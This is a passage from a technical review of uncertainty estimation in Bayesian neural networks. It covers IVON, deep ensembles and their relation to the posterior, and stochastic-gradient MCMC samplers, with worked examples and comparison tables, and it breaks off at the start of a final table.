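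None of these scores measures closeness to the posterior, and the way researchers set $\lambda$ further weakens the connection to it. With the weight decay fixed, $\lambda = 100N$ is a cold posterior at $T = 0.01$. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) tuned IVON's settings by how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers on validation data. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses $\lambda$ to control how much a language model explores during reinforcement learning. These are sensible engineering choices, but a variance tuned for a task no longer estimates posterior uncertainty.

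*Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) compared IVON, Bayes by Backprop and HMC on radio galaxy images. With $\lambda = 100N$, IVON matched Bayes by Backprop on test error and calibration after 25 minutes of training. However, IVON could not reliably recognise radio galaxies from a different survey as unfamiliar. Bayes by Backprop did this better, and HMC was the most reliable of the three. Because two approximations with similar test scores differed in their uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, better test scores are not good evidence of a better posterior.

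The best evidence that IVON can approximate a posterior is that an early version won the 2021 competition to match HMC predictions. That entry averaged five separately trained Gaussians. Its predicted class agreed with HMC's on 78.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 77.8% for the runner-up, which also combined several Gaussians. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, one IVON run was 92.7% accurate, an ensemble of five ordinary networks 93.6%, and five IVON runs together 94.4%.

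## Deep ensembles

The best variational results came from training several Gaussians separately and combining them. Deep ensembles also combine separately trained models, but each model is a single network rather than a Gaussian. Although the procedure never refers to a posterior, an ensemble came closer to the HMC reference on CIFAR-10 than mean-field variational inference did.

### Five networks, five random starts

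Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered the method as an explicitly non-Bayesian alternative. It works as follows:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and train it with log loss. For regression, the network outputs both a mean and a variance for each input.
2. Give $M$ copies of the network different random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
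3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffled in a different order.
4. Average the predicted distributions with equal weights.

The original recipe also included an optional step that added training inputs perturbed slightly to raise the loss. This step helped on some datasets, but less as the ensemble grew.

Bagging also makes the copies differ, by training each on a random resample of the data, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made the results worse. Each resample draws $N$ examples with replacement from the original $N$, which leaves out about 37% of them, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Random initialization and shuffling already made the copies differ enough.

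An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the training time, prediction time and storage of one network. The networks can train in parallel, but as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, this reduces the elapsed time but not the total computation. Training five copies of the single network from the CIFAR-10 comparison would take 2,500 epochs in total.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, while the log loss fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and 0.789. Ensembles of five had a lower log loss than MC dropout on eight of ten regression datasets, but also a higher root-mean-square error on eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher error to training on log loss instead of squared error. If so, part of the advantage in log loss probably comes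 from each network's variance output rather than from combining networks.

Deep ensembles need little tuning and work with almost any architecture, which helped make them the standard baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard, citing several independent benchmarks in which ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They add that the ensembles' lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

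### The Bayesian reading

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, object to calling deep ensembles "non-Bayesian". They treat the posterior predictive as an integral to approximate with only 10 to 100 networks. With so few networks, they argue, exact posterior samples aren't the best choice, because some could be redundant. A good set contains networks that compute different functions and lie in regions holding a lot of posterior probability. Two samples from the same mode usually make similar predictions, so the second adds little. Retraining from a new initialization usually leads to a different mode.

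They illustrate this with a small regression problem, using ten HMC chains of 500 samples each as the reference. Adding networks to the ensemble brought its predictions much closer to the reference, while adding samples from a variational Gaussian hardly helped.

Critics also object that an ensemble weights its members equally, whereas a Bayesian average weights them by posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the members have very similar losses and that the posterior has a similar shape around each, so a Bayesian average should also weight them nearly equally.

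Modes that look identical on a loss curve can hold very different amounts of probability. The posterior depends on the total loss, not the loss per image, so a mode is four times higher if its total loss is lower by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. With 40,960 training images, that is a difference of 0.00003 per image, which is much too small for training to control. A mode's probability also depends on its width. In a network with 272,000 weights, a mode that is 0.0005% wider along every weight has four times the volume.

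Unequal masses would do little harm if they were unrelated to the predictions, since the errors would tend to average out over many modes. Nobody has measured whether masses and predictions are related in a large network. Sampling doesn't automatically solve the problem, because several chains that each stay in their starting mode also produce an equally weighted average over modes.

### More members, same bias

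Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what an ensemble converges to. They treat training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps and assume that the loss has a countable number of local minima $m_1, m_2, \dots$ Each minimum has a basin $\Theta_i$, the set of starting points from which descent leads to it. If $Q_0$ is the distribution of starting weights, then a fully trained member has the distribution

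$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i},$$

where $\delta_{m_i}$ puts all its probability on the single point $m_i$. The weight of each minimum is the chance that a random start falls in its basin. Adding members gives a better estimate of $Q_\infty$, which in general is not the posterior.

Suppose a posterior has two modes, A with 80% of the probability and B with 20%. The peaks are equally high, but A is four times as wide. Training from a random start is equally likely to reach either mode. For one input, the network at the peak of A predicts 1 and the network at the peak of B predicts 3, and predictions within each mode vary around the peak's prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5. For another input, both peaks predict 1, and the spread within each mode is the same as before.

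| Input | Exact mean | Ensemble mean | Exact variance | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes disagree | 1.4 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Modes agree | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The ensemble columns give the limit of infinitely many members. Where the modes disagree, the exact variance is 0.64 between the modes plus 0.25 within them. The ensemble overstates the variance between modes and omits the variance within them, and these errors nearly cancel. Where the modes agree, the ensemble's prediction has no uncertainty, although the exact posterior's does.

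The mean prediction has a bias of 0.6 however many networks one trains. Its random error is $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ networks, which is smaller than the bias when $M \geq 3$. In an ensemble of five, all members land in the same mode with probability $1/16$ and then show no disagreement.

More training data does not necessarily bring the ensemble closer to the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov say that as the posterior collapses onto a single model, the ensemble does too, but this requires every training run to find the best mode. If the log-likelihood is lower at B than at A by 0.001 per example, 40,960 images favour A by a factor of about $e^{41}$, and B has almost no posterior mass. Half of the ensemble still ends up at B as long as B remains a local minimum with its own basin.

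Wilson and Izmailov accept that ensembles don't converge to the posterior, but point out that Gaussian variational inference and the Laplace approximation don't either, and that practical MCMC runs are far from convergence. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls those methods Bayesian but says ensembles are not, though it doesn't reduce the error in the table.

### Exact inference under a different prior

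*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) also defends ensembles, using empirical Bayes. Empirical Bayes methods learn the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. If the prior can be any distribution, one that maximises the probability of the training data puts all its mass on weight settings that attain the highest possible likelihood. The likelihood is constant over those settings, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is then an exact Bayesian average under a learned prior made of point masses.

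The proof is correct, but it is little evidence that the ensemble's uncertainty is right, because any distribution over the best-fitting settings satisfies the same condition. If modes A and B both attained the maximum, weights of 50/50, 80/20 and 100/0 would be equally optimal, and the prior would not favor any of them. The condition also excludes every setting that fits slightly worse, so the spread within each mode disappears.

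### Widening, noise, repulsion and anchors

The missing spread is the easier error to repair. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, replace the point mass at each network with a narrow Gaussian after training. They treat only the last layer's weights for the mean prediction as random, and compute each Gaussian's width with a formula derived from the evidence lower bound. This adds a term to the predictive variance for the spread around each member, and the term goes to zero as the data grow without limit, as it should. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov recommend, also fits a Gaussian around each member.

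Neither method changes the weights of the modes. In the two-mode example, placing the right Gaussian at each mode raises the variance where the modes agree from 0 to the correct 0.25. Where they disagree, the variance rises from 1.00 to 1.25, further from the exact 0.89, because the missing variance within each mode had partly offset the error from the wrong weights.

Wild and colleagues train each ensemble member by following the gradient of the log posterior plus random noise, as in Langevin sampling, and form the ensemble from the end points of many separate runs. They prove that the distribution of each end point converges to the posterior as training time goes to infinity. The proof is for continuous time, so a practical version with finite steps still has discretisation bias. In the two-mode example, the noise would soon give the members in each mode the right spread, but reaching the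 80/20 split requires members to cross between the modes, which can take impractically long.

Wild and colleagues also study repulsion, a penalty that grows when members have similar weights, pushing them towards different minima. They prove that the objective with repulsion alone has a best distribution, but they can't guarantee that the members will follow it. When noise is added as well, they prove convergence as both the number of members and the training time go to infinity. The limit has no known formula, and it is not the Bayesian posterior, because the objective penalises distance from the prior differently. An earlier repulsive scheme by D'Angelo and Fortuin does target the posterior.

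In practice these changes made little difference. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the lowest log loss on three, the noisy one on three and the noisy repulsive one on two. Wild and colleagues explain this using a loss with 2,000 separate minima. When they trained 20 members on it, 16 ended up alone in a minimum, and all three methods put the members in the same places. With so few members and so many minima, noise only moves each network around its own solution, and repulsion has almost no effect because the members are already apart.

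Anchoring tackles a different failure. In the one-weight model from the dropout section, the loss is a parabola with a single minimum, so every member of a plain ensemble ends at the same weight and the variance is zero even after one example. Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensembles make little sense when the posterior has one mode. Anchored training, which Hoffmann and Elster list among earlier Bayesian variants, pulls each member towards its own random draw $a$ from the prior instead of towards zero. If each member also gets its own noise $e_i$ on the labels, with the same variance as the real noise, its solution is

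$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i (y_i + e_i) + a/v}{n + 1/v}, \qquad \text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{n + 1/v}{(n+1/v)^2} = \frac{1}{n + 1/v}.$$

The mean and variance equal those of the posterior, so each trained member is an exact posterior draw. The same holds for any model that is linear in its weights with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Without the label noise, the variance for ten examples and $v = 1$ would be 0.008 instead of 0.091. The proof does not apply to deep networks, because the solution is not a linear function of the labels and the anchor.

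### Networks with spare neurons

For one kind of network, an ensemble has the same form as the posterior. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies the posterior of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a Gaussian prior as the number of training examples goes to infinity. The training data are generated by a network of the same kind.

If the network has exactly as many hidden units as the true function needs, the only settings left are the true weights and their reorderings, so with $K$ units the posterior becomes $K!$ equally weighted points. A perfectly trained ensemble has the same limit, because random starting weights make every ordering equally likely. The chance of reaching each mode then equals its posterior mass, so the objection of Wild and colleagues does not apply in this case.

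A single spare unit changes this. Suppose a true unit has incoming weights $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$. Two units can share its work if one has weights $\sqrt{c}\,w_1$ and $\sqrt{c}\,w_2$ and the other has $\sqrt{1-c}\,w_1$ and $\sqrt{1-c}\,w_2$. Together they contribute

$$c\,w_2\,\phi(w_1^\top x) + (1-c)\,w_2\,\phi(w_1^\top x) = w_2\,\phi(w_1^\top x),$$

the same as before, for any share $c$ between 0 and 1. The sum of squared weights is also unchanged, so neither the data nor the prior's density favours one value of $c$ over another. The posterior spreads along a continuous curve however much data arrive, and no set of isolated points can match it. With more spare units the curves become higher-dimensional surfaces.

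The posterior is still uneven along the curve because the volume of nearby settings varies. Rügamer gives the exact distribution of the shares. For a network with five inputs and one true unit split in two, $c$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. There is no reason to expect training to produce this distribution, since each member's share depends on its starting weights and optimiser.

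He tested the theory by fitting networks with 5 to 40 hidden units to between 64 and 16,384 examples generated by a network with five. He sampled the posterior with chains started from the members of a trained ensemble. In the fitted network with five units, the variance of the weights across orderings stayed constant as the data grew, while the variance within a single ordering vanished. In the larger networks, the sampled shares closely followed the predicted distribution.

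This extra uncertainty doesn't affect the predictions, but it matters for procedures that use the weights directly, such as continual learning, which can misjudge which weights are important. The theorem is only somewhat reassuring about prediction, because it applies only when there are enough data to identify the function. The ensemble then matches the posterior, but epistemic uncertainty is zero and a single network would do. With few examples, the chains predicted better than the ensemble they started from.

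### What the members disagree about

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reflect limited data, but all members of an ensemble are trained on the same data. They can differ only because of randomness in training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much epistemic uncertainty an ensemble misses as a result.

They use the bootstrap as the standard of comparison. It refits the model many times, each time giving the training examples new random weights, to imitate drawing new datasets. They prove that for large datasets the disagreement among the refitted models matches the Bayesian epistemic entropy. Each refit of a network also has its own random seed, so they split the total disagreement into a part from the seed and a part from the resampling. They measured both parts on CIFAR-10 with 25 reweighted datasets and 25 networks trained on each.

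| Dataset | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ensemble's entropy relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The part due to the seed was larger on all four datasets, and ensembles captured most of it. When the columns are combined, an ensemble recovers roughly 88% of the bootstrap total on CIFAR-10 but only about half on the skin lesions. The shortfall was largest on the smallest dataset, where people most need to know about uncertainty from limited data.

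The results are weaker evidence for ensembles than Jain and Bates take them to be, because the proof needs the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which neural networks violate. In the one-weight model, which satisfies those conditions, the seed part is zero and resampling accounts for everything. So the experiments show that ensembles and bootstrapped networks disagree about similar inputs, but not that either matches the posterior.

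Different seeds also don't guarantee different functions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. In image recognition, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network. On graphs, the gain was under 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression. Ensembles of ten showed virtually the same pattern as ensembles of five.

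On a benchmark for predicting traffic speeds, the log loss was 2.51 for one network and 2.39 for an ensemble of five. A baseline that predicted the same average and spread everywhere did better, at 1.37, and a variational Bayesian version of the network reached 1.32. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results, which indicates that their weights differed, but the members computed nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this: if the members' predictions fit the labelled nodes and change little between neighbouring nodes, the members cannot disagree much at nodes well connected to the labelled ones.

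### Wider networks disagree less

Disagreement can also shrink simply because the networks get larger. To explain why, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a simpler case, in which each ensemble member is itself the average of a group of networks. With 16 networks per group, the group averages in the two-mode example have a variance of only $1/16$ where the modes disagree, compared with 1 for single networks. The other $15/16$ is variance within the groups. As the groups grow, their averages all converge to 2, which is the wrong answer.

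Kirsch grouped 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers collapsed and gradually became less useful for recognising those photographs as unfamiliar. He suggests that a wide network behaves like such a group, because each layer averages over many units. In plain networks trained on handwritten digits, epistemic entropy fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed about the same. Other explanations also fit these results, but he recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting a large trained network into smaller ones and comparing their predictions.

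He also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, in which he says every random start leads to the same function. That holds only if the networks' outputs are negligible before training. Under the usual scaling, an infinitely wide network starts as a random function, and away from the data some of that randomness remains after training. The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network doesn't narrow to a single function either, as the Gaussian process in the comparison by Foong and colleagues showed. An ensemble whose members stop disagreeing as width grows is therefore moving away from the exact posterior.

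Ensemble disagreement may still rank inputs usefully when its magnitude shrinks. In the digit experiment, wider networks detected unfamiliar images slightly better, although their entropies were lower. Users can still rely on disagreement to send doubtful cases to a person when the network is larger, but a threshold chosen on a small network would flag too few cases.

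## Sampling with minibatches

Every step of the HMC reference run needed a gradient over all 40,960 training images. Ordinary training updates the weights after each minibatch of, say, 80 images, so one epoch gives 512 updates instead of one. Stochastic-gradient samplers also update after each minibatch, but the random error in the minibatch gradients makes their samples deviate from the posterior unless the step size shrinks towards zero.

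### Langevin steps on part of the data

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, took the Langevin step, a move uphill on the log posterior plus Gaussian noise, and replaced the full gradient with a minibatch estimate. With $N$ training examples and a minibatch $B$ of $n$ examples, **stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics** (SGLD) is

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\left[\nabla\log p(\theta) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i|x_i,\theta)\right] + \sqrt{\varepsilon_t}\,\xi.$$

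Without the last term this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with weight decay.

The update contains injected noise with variance $\varepsilon_t$ and minibatch gradient noise with variance $\varepsilon_t^2V/4$, where $V$ is the variance of the minibatch gradient around the true gradient. The gradient noise shrinks faster as the step size decreases, so with small enough steps the injected noise dominates and the update becomes an ordinary Langevin step. A Metropolis–Hastings test would then accept nearly every proposal, so Welling and Teh leave it out.

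The step sizes have to satisfy

$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \varepsilon_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the chain reach the high-probability region from any starting point, and the second keeps the total gradient noise finite. A schedule such as $\varepsilon_t = a(b+t)^{-\gamma}$ with $0.5 < \gamma \le 1$ meets both conditions. To estimate a posterior average, one weights each sample by its step size.

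Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, proved that SGLD with decreasing steps is consistent, and found that the best schedule shrinks the steps as $t^{-1/3}$. After $m$ steps, the bias is of order $\sum\varepsilon_t^2/\sum\varepsilon_t$ and the Monte Carlo error is of order $1/\sqrt{\sum\varepsilon_t}$. With this schedule, both fall as $m^{-1/3}$. (The abstract gives this rate for the squared error, but these two terms give it for the error itself.) The error of ordinary MCMC falls as $m^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes 1,000 times as many steps with SGLD but only 100 times as many with ordinary MCMC. The best schedule violates the second condition above, so that condition is sufficient but not necessary.

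Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015) note in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that in practice people run SGLD for relatively few iterations and never reduce the step size to zero, so their estimates are not consistent. Shrinking the step size slows sampling. In a small demonstration, Welling and Teh lowered it from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the run, which for a standard normal target raises the number of steps per independent draw from about 400 to about 40,000. They suggest holding the step size constant once it is small enough that the Metropolis–Hastings rejection rate would be negligible.

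### The bias of a fixed step

The standard normal target shows how large this bias can be. With gradient noise of variance $V$, each step multiplies the variance $v$ of the chain by $(1-\varepsilon/2)^2$ and adds $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2V/4$, so the chain settles at

$$v = \frac{1+\varepsilon V/4}{1-\varepsilon/4}.$$

The denominator accounts for the discretisation bias of the full-data chain. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $V = 100$, the variance is about 1.25, and discretisation contributes only 0.0025 of that.

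$V = 100$ is realistic. By classical large-sample theory, the posterior variance is $1/(N\mathcal{I})$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information of one example, and the scaled minibatch gradient has variance $N^2\mathcal{I}/n$. Rescaling the weight so that the posterior variance is 1 makes the gradient variance $N/n$, the number of minibatches in an epoch. So $V = 100$ corresponds to a minibatch containing 1% of the data, and each step takes 0.01 epochs.

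| Gradient | Step size | Variance (exact: 1) | Steps per independent draw | Epochs per independent draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.01 | 1.003 | 399 | 399 |
| Minibatch | 0.01 | 1.253 | 399 | 4 |
| Minibatch | 0.001 | 1.025 | 3,999 | 40 |
| Minibatch | 0.0004 | 1.010 | 9,999 | 100 |
| Full data | 0.04 | 1.010 | 99 | 99 |

At the same step size, the minibatch chain needs a hundredth of the computation but has a hundred times the bias. For a bias of 1%, the two chains need the same number of epochs, so minibatches save computation here only if a larger bias is acceptable. Welling and Teh reach a similar conclusion. Once the injected noise dominates, crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, which is a full pass over the data. They acknowledge this limitation and value the method for its convenience, since the same update first optimises and then samples.

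If $V$ is known, another correction takes less computation. In the example, injecting noise of variance 0.0075 instead of 0.01 compensates for the 0.0025 that the minibatch contributes, and the variance falls back to 1.0025. Vollmer and colleagues derived a modified SGLD that removes the gradient-noise bias up to first order in the step size. But $V$ is hard to know for a network, because it is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and it changes as the weights move.

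Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, use only the diagonal of the minibatch noise covariance. Their sampler has momentum, and they give each weight an artificial mass, chosen so that the minibatch noise stays a small share of the total noise, around 3% in their tests. The noise correlations between weights are then too small to matter, so the sampler subtracts only each weight's noise variance, which it re-estimates from time to time. On a network with 11,160 weights, the average loss, weight norm and training error agreed with exact HMC to within about 2%. On a network with a million weights, HMC hardly moved in the time the minibatch sampler took to spread out fully, so there was no usable reference for checking the minibatch sampler's accuracy at that size.

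### Momentum, friction and cyclical steps

SGLD explores by a random walk, which is slow. Stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) adds the momentum $r$ of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The simplest version uses leapfrog steps with minibatch gradients, but every noisy gradient adds energy on average, and nothing removes it. SGHMC therefore adds friction. With step size $h$, friction $\gamma$ and a minibatch estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient of $U$, each step is

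$$r \leftarrow r - h\,\hat g - \gamma h\,r + \sqrt{2\gamma h}\;\xi, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,r.$$

Friction removes energy and the injected noise replaces it. When the two balance, the momentum variance is roughly $1 + hV/(2\gamma)$ instead of 1, so more friction means less bias. But strong friction also quickly randomizes the chain's direction, making it move more like a random walk. As with SGLD, the bias vanishes only if the step size decays.

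A small step also makes it hard for the chain to leave a mode. Cyclical SGLD therefore raises and lowers the step size repeatedly. Each cycle starts with large steps that can move the chain to a new region, and the sampler collects samples only later, when the steps are small. In one published setup, the step falls from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-9}$ in each of four cycles. Because every cycle returns to the large step, the step size does not converge to zero and the sum of squared steps is infinite, so the consistency proof for decreasing steps does not cover this schedule. With momentum added, the cyclical sampler still came closest to the HMC reference on CIFAR-10.

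### Why the accept/reject test needs all the data

These samplers are biased because they skip the accept/reject test. Betancourt (2015) explains in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling* why it does not work to run trajectories on minibatches and then apply the test to their end points.

If a whole trajectory uses a single subset of the data, it follows the posterior of that subset, with its likelihood scaled up. A smaller step only makes it follow the wrong posterior more accurately. Betancourt estimates a mean from 500 observations with standard deviation 2, which gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.089. The average of 10 observations typically differs from the full average by about 0.63, so the trajectory circles a point seven posterior standard deviations from the right one. Even with half the data, that point is typically one posterior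 standard deviation off.

Using a fresh subset at every step lets some errors cancel, but the total error disappears only if the subsets' gradients average to the full gradient. Betancourt shows that going through every subset in order and then in reverse guarantees this. That uses all the data, and it amounts to ordinary HMC with a more elaborate leapfrog scheme. With fewer subsets, the error per coordinate has a fixed size and accumulates over the coordinates, so the acceptance probability drops sharply as the dimension grows, however small the steps. Zambon and colleagues found the same on neural networks, where minibatch trajectories with a full-data acceptance test had to be extremely short to have any chance of being accepted.

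Running the acceptance test on a minibatch is no easier. If a proposal's change in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.01 across images, estimating the total change over 40,960 images from a minibatch of 80 gives a standard error of about 46, but the test depends on differences of about 1.

Approximate tests try to manage this noise. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (2013) uses a hypothesis test to decide acceptance, comparing the average change on a subset with a threshold and drawing more data if the result is inconclusive. It argues for tolerating some error in the stationary distribution to gain speed. *An Efficient Minibatch Acceptance Test for Metropolis-Hastings* (2016) uses Barker's rule, which accepts a proposal when the change in log posterior plus a random number from a fixed distribution is positive. The minibatch noise can supply part of that random number, and a correction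 variable supplies the rest.

Zhang, Cooper and De Sa (2020) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Exact Minibatch Metropolis-Hastings* that for any inexact minibatch test in a broad class, there is some target and proposal for which the chain's stationary distribution is arbitrarily far from the target, even if the error in each decision is small. In their example, a random walk along a line, a slight bias in one direction accumulates until the chain spends most of its time at the wrong end.

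Exact tests on subsets do exist. *Metropolis-Hastings with Scalable Subsampling* (2024) uses a property of the Poisson distribution. If a proposal changes the log-likelihood of example $i$ by $\Delta_i$, draw a count $S_i$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\phi_i$ and set $\phi_i' = \phi_i + \Delta_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\phi_i'}{\phi_i}\right)^{S_i}\right] = e^{\Delta_i}.$$

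An example with a count of zero contributes a factor of 1 regardless of $\Delta_i$, so the sampler can skip that example. The product over all examples is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood ratio. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) keeps acceptance high in another way, by computing the trajectory and the acceptance probability on the same subset.

Zhang and colleagues' own exact test, TunaMH, needs an upper limit on how much a proposal can change each example's loss. If this limit is $c$ for every example, TunaMH evaluates on average $\chi N^2c^2 + Nc$ examples per decision, where $\chi$ is a setting that trades computation for speed of convergence. They prove that any exact test in the class they study that converges at a comparable rate must evaluate a number of examples of the same order. For 40,960 images, $c = 0.01$ and $\chi = 1$, TunaMH averages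 about 168,000 evaluations, four times the dataset. It would save computation here only if no image's loss could change by more than about 0.005 per proposal. Deep networks have no tight limit of this kind that is quick to compute, and Zhang and colleagues tested the method on linear regression, logistic regression and Gaussian mixtures.

### Sweeping forwards and backwards

Betancourt's forward-and-backward sweep saves HMC no computation, because HMC has to finish the sweep before it can accept or reject a proposal. A sampler without this test can collect a sample after any step. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025) use the sweep without the test to reduce the bias. Their sampler, SMS-UBU, shuffles the data into minibatches, takes one step with each in order, goes through the same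 minibatches in reverse, and then reshuffles. Each step applies one minibatch gradient between two half-steps that solve the friction, noise and movement exactly.

The symmetry cancels the leading error term. With independently drawn minibatches, the bias in averages shrinks in proportion to the step size $h$, while SMS-UBU's bias is of order $h^2\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ weights, so halving the step size cuts SMS-UBU's bias to about a quarter. The theorem behind this result assumes that the loss on every minibatch is strongly convex, which is false for neural networks.

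In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian, the bias shrank as $h^2$. But going through shuffled minibatches without the reverse sweep did about as well, so much of the practical benefit may come from shuffling.

For neural networks, Paulin and colleagues sample an easier distribution than the posterior. They train for 15 epochs, average the weights over 5 more, and add a penalty to the log posterior that holds each weight within roughly 0.14 of that average. They then run SMS-UBU for 40 epochs, with the first 10 as burn-in. Chains started near the same solution agreed well as measured by $\hat R$. However, the penalty makes the distribution narrower than the posterior and confines it to one region, so even sampling it perfectly would not give the posterior predictive.

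The experiments included 64 such runs on each of three datasets: clothing images, celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, and chest X-rays. Ensembles of the sampled networks were slightly more accurate and clearly better calibrated than ensembles of the same number of ordinary or weight-averaged networks. On the clothing images, SGHMC and its cyclical version, which were meant to sample the whole posterior, did less well.

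These results are better evidence about prediction than about the posterior. Each sampled member took 60 epochs, compared with 15 or 20 for an ordinary ensemble member, so an ordinary ensemble with three times as many members would have been a fairer comparison. The networks also used batch normalisation, which does not fit the definition of a likelihood.

### Letting minibatch noise drive the chain

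SGLD and SGHMC need injected noise large enough to swamp the minibatch noise. A different kind of dynamics might use the minibatch noise as the only source of randomness. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, start from microcanonical Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move at constant speed and the gradient changes only the direction of travel $u$:

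$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left[\frac{\nabla\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D})}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\right].$$

The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes the component of any force along $u$, so noise can change the chain's direction but not its speed. Energy therefore can't build up, and the dynamics need no friction. Robnik and Seljak had proved that, in continuous time, the posterior is stationary for any noise strength $\eta$. The researchers drop the injected noise and rely on the noise in the minibatch gradients instead. They call the method SMILE, for stochastic microcanonical Langevin ensemble.

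The proof requires noise of equal strength in every direction, but minibatch gradients are much noisier for some weights than for others. Sommer and colleagues prove that uneven noise moves the stationary distribution away from the posterior. This is because, even with only two weights and no gradient, a chain travelling along the noisier weight tends to keep that direction, since most of the noise points along $u$ and has no effect. If the noise variance is four times as large for one weight, the chain is four times as likely to be travelling along that weight as along the other.

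The remedy, called preconditioning, is to rescale every weight by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its gradient, which makes the noise look even. The researchers measured the effect on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, adding artificial gradient noise. Their bias measure is the squared error in the average of $\theta^2$ divided by the variance of $\theta^2$. On this scale, the variance of 1.25 in the normal example scores 0.031. For a Gaussian with variances from 0.01 to 100 the results were:

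| Gradient noise | SGLD | SGHMC | SMILE, no rescaling | SMILE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Uneven | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Uneven and correlated | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Uneven, varying with position | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

Rescaling cut the bias for uneven noise to about a sixth, but the remaining bias was still not small. Its score of 0.038 corresponds to a variance error of about 28%, compared with 0.0001, or about 1.4%, for the full-data version. These figures are also optimistic for every method, because the researchers chose each step size by its error against the known answer, which nobody has for a real posterior. On a second target, a set of curved ridges, rescaling made no difference when the noise varied with position.

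Both versions failed on larger networks because single bad steps moved the chain into regions of very low probability. The final algorithm undoes a step and resets the momentum if the step's energy error exceeds roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors. It also adjusts the step size as it runs. Without the undo rule, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell to 10% accuracy, which is chance level. The rule resembles a Metropolis–Hastings rejection, but it doesn't use the acceptance probability that would restore the right distribution.

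The final method has two versions, SMILE and the rescaled pSMILE. Sommer and colleagues compared them with other minibatch samplers and deep ensembles on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and a vision transformer with 22 million weights. They used eight networks or chains for the ResNet and four for the transformer, which classified Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, log-likelihood | Transformer, accuracy | Transformer, log-likelihood |
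|---|---|---|---|---|
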